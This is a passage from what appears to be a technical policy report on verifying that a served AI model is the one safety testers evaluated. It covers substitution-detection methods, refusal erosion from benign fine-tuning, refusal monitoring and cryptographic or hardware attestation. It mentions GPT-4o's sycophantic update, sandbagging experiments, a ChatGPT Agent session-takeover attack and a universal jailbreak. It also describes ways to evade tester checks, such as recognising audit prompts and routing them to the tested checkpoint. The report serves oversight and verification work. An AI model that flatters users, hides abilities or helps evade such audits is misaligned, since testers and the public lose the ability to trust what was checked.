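Their solution is to list the authorised configurations in advance and compare the service with each of them. If *p*(*g*) is the *p*-value for configuration *g*, the tester flags the service only when the largest *p*(*g*) is at or below the chosen false-alarm rate. An honest service uses one of the listed configurations, so it is flagged only if the test wrongly rejects that configuration. At a chosen rate of 5%, this happens at most 5% of the time. With all nine configurations on the list, the false-alarm rate for Qwen3.5-27B fell from 68.6% to 1.4%. Gao and colleagues had used the same rule on a smaller scale, accepting Meta's weights at either of two levels of precision.

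CertClaim combines several kinds of evidence, such as how an agent alternates between editing and testing code, how much text it writes, and how it answers separate probe questions. All of this evidence must fit a single configuration. If each kind could be matched to a different configuration, a substitute would pass when its coding style fit one authorised configuration and its probe answers fit another. When Lu and colleagues allowed separate matching for a 4-bit version running in an authorised configuration, detection fell from 100% to 66.7%.

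CertClaim still failed to distinguish some very closely related models. Lu and colleagues blended the weights of the coding model Devstral with those of its predecessor, and the method mostly missed blends in which the predecessor made up a quarter or less. Two checkpoints from the last days of one training run might be just as hard to tell apart, though Lu and colleagues didn't test that case.

A developer and a tester could agree on a list of configurations before launch, but the tester would then need sample answers from each one. For an unreleased model, only the developer can provide them. A longer list also makes substitution easier, since the substituted model has to resemble only one configuration on it. Listing a configuration doesn't make it safe, so if one has a looser filter, the tester should either test that filter or say that its findings don't cover it.

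### When only some replies come from another model

A developer could also send only some requests to another model. This can have an ordinary purpose, such as using a smaller model for easy questions or, as with Fable 5.1, an older one for requests that the filters flag. Undeclared routing is a problem for testers because most replies still come from the model the developer says it is serving.

Say that a share *r* of replies comes from another model, which gives a telltale answer with probability *t*, and that the promised model never gives that answer. Each query then has a chance *rt* of revealing the substitution. Over *N* independent queries, the chance of seeing at least one telltale answer is

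1 − (1 − *rt*)ᴺ

With *t* = 0.2 and *N* = 300, a tester has about a 95% chance of catching a developer that diverts 5% of its requests. If the developer diverts only 1%, the chance falls to 45%, and the tester needs about 1,500 queries to get back to 95%.

In practice, even the promised model usually gives the telltale answer some of the time. If it does so once in a thousand queries, a tester who sends 300 queries and flags the first telltale answer has about a 26% chance of accusing an honest developer. The tester therefore has to count telltale answers and set a threshold, which takes more queries. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) shows that the number needed to detect a share *r* grows in proportion to 1/*r* if the promised model almost never gives the telltale answer, but in proportion to 1/*r*² if the two models' answers largely overlap. Detecting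 a 1% share instead of a 10% share therefore takes about ten times as many queries in the first case and a hundred times as many in the second.

The formula also assumes that the developer diverts requests at random. If the developer diverts only biology questions, testers who send 300 harmless coding questions won't detect it, even if it diverts every one. Testers need prompts from each subject they care about, including subjects where filters may interfere with the answers.

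IRIS, a method by Zhang and colleagues, identifies language models by asking them for random digits, numbers or strings. Models are bad at producing random output, and each deviates from randomness in its own way. IRIS measures 179 features of the replies, such as how often symbols repeat, and uses them to train a classifier to recognise each model. Before querying the suspect service, the tester runs a small pilot on known models to decide how many queries to send. IRIS can also estimate the share of requests that the service diverts to another model, and identify that model if it is in the reference library.

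The researchers simulated services that mixed replies from 17 models. They excluded 54 of the 272 possible pairs as too hard to separate. Some of these were close relatives, such as models from the same family, but a developer who replaces a tested model is quite likely to use a close relative. In a live audit of open models, IRIS could tell apart 14 of 15 pairs of companies serving the same model, apparently because of differences in precision and low-level software. IRIS therefore detects ordinary differences in how a model is served, as well as substitutions of one model for another.

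Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, try to separate the two by looking at individual replies. They reason that an honest change, such as a higher temperature, shifts all the replies together, whereas a partial substitution leaves most of them alone and adds a few that look odd. They run the promised model on their own computers and measure how surprising it finds each reply:

*z* = Σ(*s* − *H*) / √(Σ*σ*²)

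Here *s* is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave each token, *H* is the expected value of *s* at that point, and *σ*² is the variance of *s*. API-TAIL finds the single temperature at which the scores for the whole batch come closest to cancelling out. It then counts the replies that still have *z* above 3 and flags the service if there are more than honest configurations would normally produce. For short replies from the open model Qwen3.8-27B, the limit was 7 out of 200.

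The list of honest configurations mattered here too. Some services use settings that discourage the model from repeating itself. Mei and colleagues falsely flagged the model developer's own service 26.9% of the time when they left these settings off the list, and 3.5% of the time or less when they included them.

In the same comparison, a version of Gao and colleagues' test had no power to detect a 10% substitution with 200 requests. Mei and colleagues gave it only two replies per prompt, which is a harsh condition. But in a separate check with ten replies per prompt, it also detected neither of the two substitutes they tried.

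API-TAIL performed worst in a case close to the one safety testers face, where the substitute was the previous version of the model, Qwen3.6-27B, running on the developer's own platform. On long answers with default settings, API-TAIL detected the substitute at most 7% of the time, even when the substitute wrote a quarter of the replies. When another company served the same older version, API-TAIL detected it 69% of the time at a 10% share of replies, so the way a company serves a substitute can evidently hide it almost completely.

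API-TAIL also requires the promised model's weights, which testers of closed models rarely have. Log-probabilities would help only partly. When Mei and colleagues used just the 20 most likely tokens at each position, detection was unchanged for short replies but fell from 69% to 8% for long ones.

### Fresh references in long conversations

Many safety tests involve long conversations or hundreds of agent steps, and earlier messages influence a model's style. *Contagious Fingerprints* (Tian, 2026) found that a model that takes over a conversation starts to write like the model that began it. A classifier correctly identified DeepSeek's replies as not Claude Sonnet's 97% of the time in DeepSeek's own conversations, but only 72% of the time in a conversation DeepSeek had taken over from Sonnet.

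Long conversations also change how an honest model behaves. Asked for a random digit, one of Google's Gemma models chose 3 in 94% of fresh conversations and 7 in 77% of long ones. When Tian compared answers from long conversations with reference answers from fresh ones, a standard MMD test flagged all nine honest models in at least 55% of repetitions. A tester therefore has to repeat the full conversation, including every earlier reply.

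Tian's own method, LINEUP, sends the promised model the same conversation at about the same time as the suspect service answers it. The tester collects four reference replies and ranks the suspect reply among them by how much it resembles the promised model's writing. If the service is running the promised model, its reply is equally likely to take any of the five ranks. One low rank is weak evidence, so LINEUP combines the ranks from several turns. Four turns take 16 reference calls, which cost about $0.45 for Claude Sonnet 5.5.

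The delay between collecting the replies and the references may matter a lot. In an earlier run, Tian collected the references two to four days after the replies, and LINEUP wrongly rejected 3 of 24 honest Sonnet sessions. That is weak evidence by itself, since a test with a 5% false-alarm rate would wrongly reject three or more of 24 sessions about 12% of the time. But a safety tester's stored answers will often be several weeks old by launch, and nobody has established how long references stay usable.

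LINEUP suits a customer who suspects a reseller, because the developer's official service provides a trustworthy reference. A tester who suspects the developer has no such reference. The tester could ask the developer to keep the tested checkpoint running after launch and query both versions at once, but the developer could answer both sets of queries from the released model. Comparing the supposedly preserved checkpoint's answers with the tester's stored ones gives some protection, but the age of the stored answers then becomes a problem again.

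The published results come from different models and tasks, so the table below can't be used to rank the methods. Each method in the table depends on some kind of access to a genuine reference.

| Method | What the tester needs | False alarms | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Model Equality Testing**, Gao and colleagues | About 10 stored or fresh reference answers per prompt | 5% target in simulations | Median of 77.4% for quantized or watermarked models |
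| **CertClaim**, Lu and colleagues | Sample coding sessions from every authorised configuration | Consistent with the 5% target in all 18 settings | 97% on average when false alarms are 1% |
| **IRIS**, Zhang and colleagues | Random-number answers from the promised model and likely substitutes | 1.7% | 85% on average for a 30% share of replies and 80 queries, on the 218 separable pairs |
| **API-TAIL**, Mei and colleagues | The promised model's weights | At most 6.9% on 26 honest endpoints | At least 69% in 13 of 16 settings, for a 10% share of replies and 200 queries |
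| **LINEUP**, Tian | Simultaneous access to a genuine copy of the model | 5.6% | 81% of substitute sessions after four turns |

### Stored answers, variants and recognisable prompts

These tests require several answers to the same prompt and a note of the settings. Safety evaluations often don't record these, and a tester may have only one long transcript for each task, or just the scores. Ten short continuations of each of 25 harmless prompts would be enough for a basic comparison, and even a tester with three days of access would have time to collect them. A tester can't collect them once the developer has withdrawn the checkpoint.

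A safeguards-removed variant differs from the released model by design, so a tester learns nothing new when a comparison flags a difference between them. A tester that also has the launch version or a candidate for it, as METR and SecureBio did with GPT-5.6 Sol, should store answers from that model as well as from the variant.

Even if the launch version matches the release, the tester doesn't know whether the variant with refusals removed came from the same checkpoint. The tester could compare that variant with the launch version on harmless prompts, but would first need to know how much removing refusals normally changes a model's responses to them.

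A developer that recognises the test prompts can defeat the comparison by sending them to the tested checkpoint, without changing the released model. Recognising them may be easy. Tian trained a simple text classifier that identified 98% of common probe questions, such as requests for random numbers, while mistaking only 1% of real user requests for probes. Fill-in-the-blank questions about obscure facts were much harder to spot. In Lu and colleagues' experiments, CertClaim caught only 15% of services using the 4-bit model once their providers could answer half of one type of probe with the genuine model.

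Audits are harder to detect when they use realistic tasks. Given ten leaked audits, a classifier recognised at least 99.6% of CertClaim's artificial coding tasks. When the tasks were real issues from the same software projects that other customers worked on, it recognised at most 1.1%, about the same as the rate at which it mistook ordinary requests for audits.

Ristea and Mavroudis suggest dividing the prompts into a public set, which anyone can use to repeat the check, and a private set that the tester changes over time. If the public prompts get the old answers but the private ones don't, the developer has probably adapted to the public set. They also recommend spreading the queries across accounts and locations.

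This works less well for a test that began before launch, because the developer's servers have already processed every prompt whose answer the tester stored. The tester can hide the important prompts among thousands of others, but a developer that keeps full logs could recognize them all. New prompts won't be in the logs, but the tester needs either the model's weights or a trusted copy of the tested model to interpret the answers.

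With the developer's help, a tester could prepare a secret signal before launch. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution*, propose SUMMARK, which uses the short reasoning summaries that some services display. An auditor assigns each model a secret set of words and trains a small add-on that makes those words slightly more frequent in the model's summaries. Later, the auditor counts the words in a published summary to check which model it fits. The developer can run the add-on, but the design assumes that the developer never sees the secret key or the word lists.

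SUMMARK tests only the summary, so a developer could use the promised model to write the summary and another model to write the answer. To rule this out, the auditor would need some further link between the summary and the answer, or attestation (a signed statement from secure hardware about what is running on it). SUMMARK also defines a model by its family and size, so two checkpoints of the same model would count as one.

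## Fine-tuning and other changes after the test

When a comparison shows that a model has changed since the test, whether a safety finding still holds depends on what the developer changed and what the tester measured.

| Change | Findings at risk | Findings that usually survive |
|---|---|---|
| **Further training** | Refusals, honesty, resistance to jailbreaks, and skills related to the new data | Lack of a skill unrelated to the new data |
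| **New system prompt** | Refusals, tone, and willingness to act without asking | Abilities measured in a safeguards-removed variant |
| **Altered filters** | How well the product blocks misuse | Anything measured with the filters off |
| **New tools, or more computing per task** | Upper estimates of ability | Refusals of plain requests in a chat |
| **Different routing** | Any finding, for requests that now go to another model | Findings about requests that still reach the tested model |

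### How little training it takes

Further training is the hardest of these changes to judge, because harmless data can weaken a model's refusals. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) trained eight open chat models on ordinary material such as general instructions, coding exercises, maths problems and medical exam questions. Most runs used LoRA, a low-compute method that trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged. A typical run took 200 steps and covered 1,600 examples. The researchers then sent each model 288 harmful requests. Compliance rose by at least 10 percentage points in 84 of the 138 fine-tuned models.

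LoRA fine-tuning on Alpaca, a public dataset of general instructions, weakened refusals in all 21 runs on the seven main models, raising compliance with harmful requests by a median of 22 points. Llama-3.1-8B's compliance rose from 0.7% to between 34% and 59% after LoRA training on instructions or coding exercises. Training on maths or medical questions mostly did not weaken refusals, but the maths problems raised compliance in one model, OLMo-2-13B, by 23 to 35 points. Runs that differed only in their random seed could end up as much as 26 points apart. A developer therefore can't conclude that an update left refusals intact just because the training data were harmless.

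In runs that ended with weaker refusals, the weakening also began early. Compliance typically rose by 9 points in the first 25 fine-tuning steps, out of an eventual 22.

Cao and colleagues also trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a network's internal activity, on each original model and applied it unchanged to the fine-tuned versions. At the last token of the request, the probe still separated harmful requests from harmless ones almost perfectly, even in a model that complied with 92% of the harmful ones. A developer that checked its update only at that point would find nothing wrong. Just before the answer began, however, the separation had shrunk to a median of 38% of its original size in the models with weakened refusals, compared with 87% in the others.

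Researchers disagree about which data are safe. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports substantial safety losses after training on the same set of maths problems, including in Llama-3.1-8B, where Cao and colleagues found almost none. Different training recipes or scoring methods might explain this. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that seemingly trivial changes to the training setup produced surprisingly different safety results. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026) reports that conclusions can also change with the benchmark and the judge, partly because fine-tuned models sometimes give incoherent answers that automatic judges can't score reliably.

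A check in only one language can also miss the damage. In *Lost in Refusal*, Nikkumbh, Kang and Pham (2026) trained a small multilingual model on 1,800 harmless examples in English, Korean and Chinese. An automatic judge then flagged 17.9% of its Korean answers to attack prompts, up from 5.2% before the training, but detected no change in English. The Korean rate rose by a similar amount even when the training data contained no Korean. Three native speakers from outside the team, who didn't know which model had written which answer, each also found a rise, but only about 40% to 75% as large as the judge's.

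We can't infer from these experiments how much a frontier developer's updates weaken refusals, because the models were small and the training data usually contained no safety examples. Nikkumbh and colleagues reduced the Korean rise by adding repeated copies of a few dozen of the original model's refusals, but the model then refused more harmless requests. A large developer will normally do something similar, but outsiders can't see whether it did or whether the method worked.

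Small training runs can improve some abilities and weaken others. In the same study, training on 1,200 news summaries improved the model's summaries and lowered its score on general tasks. Testers worried about dangerous skills have more reason to worry about a hidden skill that one demonstration brings back, as in the sandbagging experiments by Taylor and colleagues.

A model's abilities can also change without any training. METR estimated that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a time horizon of less than an hour in Codex, OpenAI's agent software, and 2 hours 42 minutes in METR's own software. The two runs used somewhat different tasks, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a developer could make a product much more capable by improving the software around an unchanged model.

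### GPT-4o and Grok

OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT since launching it in May 2024, each involving new post-training. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the April 2025 update went wrong. It combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together they seem to have weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check.

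The new version did well in OpenAI's standard evaluations and in trials with a small number of users. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) and released the update. OpenAI did not announce it in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. A researcher who sampled GPT-4o throughout that week would have collected answers from at least three configurations under one name. The researcher would have needed the dates OpenAI published afterwards to separate them, and answers from the days of the rollout and the rollback would still be ambiguous, because different users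 could have had different versions.

The results of an earlier test of whether GPT-4o refused to help criminals might have stayed accurate all week, but the results of a test of how it responded to a user's delusions probably would not have. OpenAI concluded that there is no such thing as a "small" launch and promised to announce even subtle updates.

In the Grok episode of late 2025, everyone could see the change. Grok is xAI's chatbot, also available on the social network X. On 23 and 24 December, xAI added an "Edit Image" button to pictures on X, including those posted by other users, according to the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026). In the days that followed, users got Grok to produce sexualised images of real people. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit, estimated that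 Grok made about 3 million of them between 29 December and 8 January, including more than 23,000 of children.

The commissioner's chronology records no change to the image model itself in December. xAI had replaced its older model, Aurora, with a better one called Grok Imagine in July. Since about April, users had been able to edit pictures by tagging @Grok in a public thread. The button may not have been the main route to the abuse, since it sent people to Grok's own website and the commissioner found that the problem occurred mainly through @Grok. Perhaps the button mostly drew attention to something Grok could already do.

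The companies' own risk assessments had been out of date for months. X Corp.'s privacy assessment covered only Aurora until March 2026, eight months after the switch to Grok Imagine. xAI had assessed Grok in general but not @Grok, which it regarded as another way to reach existing services. The Privacy Commissioner of Canada disagreed, because @Grok posts its pictures where anyone in the thread can see them. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) adds that none of X's three annual risk reports under the Act assessed Grok. An outside test of Aurora would also have become outdated after the switch to Grok Imagine.

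Outsiders also had no way to check how much xAI's repairs had helped. xAI blocked such requests to @Grok on 8 January and extended the block to its other services on 14 January. Ristea and Mavroudis point out that outsiders still don't know exactly which version produced the images or which one xAI used to fix the problem. X Corp. told the commissioner that its measures had cut violations by about half, but didn't make clear what the total had been.

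### Fixes that testers prompt

Some changes after a test fix problems that the test found, which is the purpose of testing. In September 2025 OpenAI reported that CAISI had found two vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a web browser for the user. Combined with an attack on the model itself, the vulnerabilities could have let someone take over the agent's session and impersonate the user on other websites. CAISI's attack worked about half the time, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. Anthropic reported the same month that a universal jailbreak found with its government testers had led it to restructure its safeguards instead of only blocking that attack.

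In these cases, the tests could succeed only if the developers changed their products before release. A tester who reports a flaw should expect the released product to differ from the tested one, and needs to check that the developer has removed the flaw without changing much else. The tester needs to repeat the original attack and also try new variations on it, because a developer could pass the repeat by blocking only the exact prompts in the tester's report.

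How much the tester should repeat depends on where the developer made the repair. A new filter doesn't change the model's weights, so earlier results about the model's abilities still apply. Retraining may change other behaviour, so the tester should then repeat a broader sample of its tests. A developer could also use a genuine fix to hide unrelated changes. A dated list of every change between the test and the release would make this harder, because the tester could compare the list with the differences it finds.

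This requires access after the repair, and AISI did not get usable access when it tried to verify GPT-5.5's final cyber safeguards. METR was able to retest GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. OpenAI told METR on 11 November that the checkpoint it had received four days earlier was final. The next day, OpenAI warned that a bug might have affected the results and said METR should ideally rerun its evaluations. METR did so, and the main results in its report come from after the warning.

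METR learned of the bug only two days before it sent OpenAI a preliminary report on 14 November. OpenAI says the work spanned two weeks and was done on the "locked checkpoint". Both statements fit METR's dates, but a reader could easily think that METR spent the whole two weeks testing the final model.

### Daily monitoring

Once a model is on sale, a tester can look for changes without waiting for an announcement. It can send the same private set of harmful prompts every day and count how many the model answers instead of refusing. The count will vary by chance, so the tester needs a rule that ignores ordinary bad days but notices a lasting shift. The British statistician E. S. Page published a suitable one in 1954, the cumulative sum or CUSUM:

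*S*ₜ = max(0, *S*ₜ₋₁ + *x*ₜ − *k*)

Here *x*ₜ is the number of prompts the model answers on day *t*, and *k* is an allowance that the tester subtracts each day. The running total *S* starts at zero and can't go below it. The tester raises an alarm when *S* reaches a threshold *h*.

If a tester sends 200 prompts a day and the baseline refusal rate is 96%, the model answers 8 prompts on an average day. If the refusal rate drops to 94%, it answers 12, so the tester might set *k* halfway between, at 10. While the rate is unchanged, the daily count is usually below 10 and *S* stays near zero. After a drop, the excess over 10 accumulates in *S*. With *h* = 15, counts of 18 and 21 on consecutive days would raise *S* from zero to 8 and then 19, which sets off the alarm.

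| True refusal rate | Average prompts answered per day | Average daily excess over *k* | Average time to an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| **96%** (no change) | 8 | −2 | About 11 years (a false alarm) |
| **94%** | 12 | +2 | About 8 days |
| **90%** | 20 | +10 | About 2 days |

A simpler rule would treat each day separately and raise an alarm at 19 or more answers. It would produce a false alarm about once every six years, but would take a month on average to detect the drop to 94%. CUSUM detects small, lasting changes much faster because it adds up small excesses.

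These figures assume that the tester knows the baseline exactly and that the answers are independent. Even a small error in the baseline can greatly increase false alarms. If the true refusal rate was 95% all along, the model answers 10 prompts a day, *S* no longer tends to fall, and false alarms occur roughly every five weeks. A fixed prompt set helps a little by making the daily count steadier than the calculation assumes, since the model always refuses some prompts and always answers others. Changes in routing or server settings can make the count less steady, so the tester should use several weeks of real data to choose *k* and *h*.

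It would also help to keep a separate count for each language. Suppose 20 of the 200 prompts are in Korean and the model deteriorates as much as the one that Nikkumbh and colleagues trained. The judge would flag about 2.5 more answers a day, raising the average to 10.5, barely above *k*. A separate Korean count would rise from about 1 a day to between 3 and 4, which is a much clearer signal. The set should also include harmless prompts, because a sudden rise in flagged answers to them suggests that the judge is reacting to a new style of writing. If the judge is a commercial model, the tester also has to make sure that nobody has updated it.

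Monitoring detects only the behaviours that the prompts test. A count of refusals would probably have missed GPT-4o's flattery, and text prompts sent to Grok would have revealed nothing about its image editing. The tester also needs to replace some prompts regularly, in case the developer learns to recognise them, and measure a baseline for the new ones before relying on them.

An alarm shows that the refusal rate has probably changed, but the cause could be retraining, a new filter or a fault. The tester still has to work out which findings to retest.

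### When to test again

Repeating every test after every change would be too expensive, so someone has to decide which updates can rely on earlier results. METR made such a decision for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It had already concluded that further "incremental development" beyond GPT-5 was unlikely to create risks from AI that makes AI research more than ten times faster, or from AI that can acquire resources and keep itself running without human control. METR defined incremental as an improvement no greater than the one from OpenAI's o3 to GPT-5, with no meaningful risk-relevant change to the model's architecture or to what it could access. METR therefore had to establish only whether the new model fitted that definition, rather than carry out a full assessment.

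The time horizon was in line with the trend, but METR couldn't settle the question with its own measurements, so it also relied on OpenAI's answers to a questionnaire, none of which it verified. OpenAI stated that the model's abilities matched what it expected from the increase in training compute, that it had shared any technique known to improve performance drastically, and that it knew of no evidence that directly contradicted METR's core results. It also said that there had been no direct training pressure on the model to hide misaligned reasoning, that it did not rely on the model internally for critical safety work, and that it let the model perform security-critical functions only with some human oversight.

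A false answer from OpenAI could have invalidated METR's conclusion. For instance, if OpenAI had withheld a technique that doubled the model's performance, METR would have measured the time horizon of a weaker system than the one OpenAI could run. METR had other evidence for its conclusion, such as benchmark scores, but some of that also came from OpenAI.

METR also gave its conclusion a time limit. It extrapolated past progress and estimated that OpenAI's models would reach a time horizon of at most about 13 hours by April 2026. It considered a time horizon below 20 hours too short for a model to pose the two risks. The forecast covered six months and excluded exceptional breakthroughs or unusually large increases in computing power. GPT-5.6 Sol came out in June 2026, just after that period, but the estimates of its time horizon depended so heavily on how METR treated cheating that it is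 hard to say whether the forecast was accurate.

METR now thinks its definition of "incremental" was partly circular, because a tester has to measure a model's abilities before knowing whether the improvement was small enough to skip measuring them. It prefers to define future development by inputs such as elapsed time and computing power. Those inputs make sense for forecasting abilities but would be a poor trigger for retesting refusals, because the training runs by Cao and colleagues used negligible computing power and still ruined the refusals of several models.

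A developer that signs the EU's Code of Practice agrees to update its report on a model when it has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for the model's risks being acceptable has been "materially undermined". The Code's examples of possible causes include further post-training, new tools and more computing power per task. If the cause is a deliberate change, the developer must finish updating the report before releasing that change. It must also update the reports on its most capable models at least every six months, with exceptions such as when the model hasn't changed.

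California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, requires a developer to publish a report when it releases a new frontier model or "a substantially modified version" of an existing one. Ristea and Mavroudis say the law makes developers disclose and justify any substantial modification. But the law largely lets developers decide what counts as substantial, though large developers must explain in a published framework how they decide. Outsiders can at least compare a developer's later conduct with its stated criteria.

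Both texts rely on the developer to recognise that a change matters. OpenAI expected its April 2025 update to be subtle, so it might honestly have decided that neither trigger applied. Neither text gives the original outside tester a general right to repeat its test, and the developer can update its report using its own results.

The EU's Digital Services Act has a trigger for risk assessment that doesn't depend on a change to the model. The European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) announced an investigation into, among other things, whether X submitted a special risk assessment before deploying Grok functions with a "critical impact" on its risks. Vergnolle was still awaiting the outcome in December 2026. Such a rule could cover a new button or a new place to use an old model, which a tester looking only for new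 weights would miss.

For voluntary testing, a developer and tester could agree on different triggers for retesting different findings. Refusal tests take little enough work to repeat after any change to the weights, system prompt or filters. Tests of dangerous abilities take much more work, so they could wait for new tools, a large training run, an unexpected jump in the developer's own scores or the end of a fixed period. If the public got a new way to use the model, the tester would need to reassess misuse even if the model stayed the same. The tester would depend on the developer to report most of these events, but could use its daily monitoring as a partial check. If the monitoring raises an alarm and the developer has reported no change, the tester can ask what happened on that date.

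## Proving which model was tested and which is being served

If the tester asks what happened on that date, the developer can reply that nothing changed, and nobody outside the company can check. To let outsiders check, a developer has to prepare before the test. It can publish a commitment to the model it hands over, show the tester that the answers come from that model, and later show customers that their answers come from it too.

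### The protocol step by step

In the invented Model X example, an institute tested the model in March and the developer launched it in April. In March the developer lists every part of the configuration, from the weights to the serving software, and computes a cryptographic hash of each, like the ones auditors use for firmware. Nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash, so the developer can't publish a hash in March and later find a different model that matches it.

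A short item such as a system prompt needs extra protection, because a rival could guess the text, hash the guess and see whether it matches. To prevent this, the developer joins the item *m* to a secret random string *s* before hashing, and publishes only the result:

*C* = H(*s*, *m*)

Cryptographers call *C* a commitment. In a dispute, the developer can give *s* and *m* to the tester, who repeats the calculation.

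The developer then signs the list with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the developer approved this exact list. Someone who downloads a signed open-weight model can likewise check that the file came from its maker. Signing achieves less for a closed model, because customers never receive the file and the developer could sign one model and serve another. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) points out that a signed receipt is only a statement by the party whose cheating the customer wants to detect.

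Next, the developer enters the signed list in a public log that records the date and allows additions but no changes. Without the date, a developer could wait for the findings and then choose which of several checkpoints to claim the institute had tested. A checkpoint's name alone can't prove which version was tested. Ristea and Mavroudis give the example of Git, which programmers use to track versions of their code. A programmer can move a tag such as "release 1.0" to a different version, but Git computes a commit hash from the content itself, so the hash always refers to the same version.

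During the test, the institute receives evidence that the model's answers came from the logged configuration, and it publishes the hashes with its findings. In April, the released service supplies the same kind of evidence with its replies. If every entry matches, the March findings apply to the April product. If only the filter's entry differs, the institute needs to retest only the protections against misuse. A single hash for the whole configuration would not reveal which part had changed.

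The evidence is much harder to produce than the hashes. The developer can produce it with special hardware or a mathematical proof, or by letting someone else repeat the calculation. When the tested and released weights differ, the developer can also try to prove how one came from the other.

### Hardware attestation

A trusted execution environment, or enclave, is a part of a computer whose memory the machine's owner can't read or alter by ordinary means. When the enclave starts, a secure chip produces a signed statement, called an attestation, by hashing the firmware and software and signing the hashes with a key that nobody is supposed to be able to extract.

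Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, built a prototype that uses enclaves for both the test and the service:

1. The tester and the developer each check the enclave's attestation, to make sure that it is running the software they agreed on.
2. The developer uploads the weights and the tester uploads its questions and scoring code, both encrypted so that only the enclave can read them.
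3. The enclave runs the test and publishes the score in a public log, with an attestation that links it to the hashes of the model and the test.
4. After release, another enclave looks up the log entry and refuses to load weights with a different hash.
5. That enclave signs each reply to a customer, linking the reply to the prompt, the model and the test score.

The developer never sees the questions, so it can't train on them or send them to a special model, as it could in a comparison of outputs. The weights also stay hidden from the tester.

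Schnabl and colleagues ran three benchmarks, with 500 prompts each, on a version of Llama 3.1 8B compressed to 4 bits. The enclave cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, 2.2 times as much as an ordinary processor with the same number of cores. It cost about 48 times as much as an ordinary GPU, which cost $0.12, mostly because their type of enclave, Amazon's Nitro, could not use a GPU. The enclave ran at 1.84 tokens per second, so a test that used ten million tokens, fewer than CAISI's cyber assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 used, would take about two months.

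An enclave with a GPU is expected to bring the overhead down to as little as five times. However, a frontier model needs several GPUs, and in 2025 the protected mode of Nvidia's H100 chip did not extend across them.

The tester still has to trust the company that makes the hardware. In the prototype this was Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, so Nitro might be an awkward choice for testing Claude. Researchers have also found several ways to attack enclaves. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same test on hardware from different makers, so that each party can choose which attestation to believe. But every additional system gets a copy of the weights and the questions, and an attacker who broke into any one of them could steal both.

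Physical attacks are a particular concern in safety tests. Companies usually rent enclaves to protect their data from the cloud provider, but in a safety test the developer being tested may own the building and can work on the machine for as long as it likes. According to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, Nvidia excludes "sophisticated physical attacks" from what the H100's protected mode is meant to withstand.

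An attestation is also informative only if the tester knows what the attested software does. A developer could write a program that loads the promised weights but ignores them and forwards every question to another model, and the program's hash would still be genuine. Schnabl and colleagues therefore publish the enclave's software and build instructions, so that anyone can rebuild it and compare hashes. A developer that keeps its serving software secret would instead have to let the tester inspect it.

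### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets a developer show that the committed weights produced a reply, without revealing the weights or requiring anyone to trust a chip. The developer first has to express the model's calculations as equations. Most of the computation is matrix multiplication, where each number in the result is a long sum of products.

Checking a sum of a billion terms would normally mean adding them all up again. The sumcheck protocol needs only about 30 short rounds, because each round halves the number of terms. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes the protocol as one of the main building blocks of these proofs. In every round the checker sends a random number, and the developer replies with a small polynomial that must agree with its previous answer. A developer that began with a false total would need extremely lucky random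 numbers to stay consistent to the end. In practice, the software gets the random numbers by hashing the proof so far, so the checker doesn't have to be present. For steps that aren't simple sums, such as exponentials, the developer proves that each input-output pair appears in a table fixed in advance.

Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced the FlashProve system in November. The largest model in the experiments is Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which has about 400 billion weights and uses about 16 billion of them for any one token. Anthropic suggests that proofs like FlashProve's could also help verify compliance with requirements on the pace of AI development.

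According to Song, FlashProve takes 71 to 93 times as long to produce a proof as an ordinary serving system takes to process the same text. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, reports that it handles about 111 tokens per second on one H100, in batches of 24 passages of 1,024 tokens each. By default, a proof checks only one token per passage, the model's most likely continuation. A batch therefore takes nearly four minutes and yields 24 checked tokens. An optional setting checks every token of a stored reply, but by a looser standard.

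FlashProve doesn't check the random choice of words that most services use, and it accepts a reply that the provider cut short as if it were complete. The limit of 1,024 tokens is probably a bigger obstacle for safety testers than the cost, since AISI let GPT-5.5 use up to 100 million tokens in a single attempt at a simulated attack.

Solberg's own system, Sable, covers whole replies, including the random choices and the point at which the model stops. It handles up to 16,384 tokens. On models with about 30 billion weights, a proof took 41 to 50 times as long as computing the reply and cost 6.4 cents for a request of 4,096 tokens. Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 of them would leak a closed model's weights, so Sable is suitable only for open-weight models.

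FlashProve and Sable both prove the computations of a modified model. A proof needs one exact answer, but rounding on ordinary AI chips can vary from run to run, so both systems replace the model with a version that uses only whole numbers. For the 32-billion-weight Qwen2.5, Sable's version chose the same most likely token as the original at 86.3% of positions. FlashProve's version differed from the original at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts and 9.4% in another.

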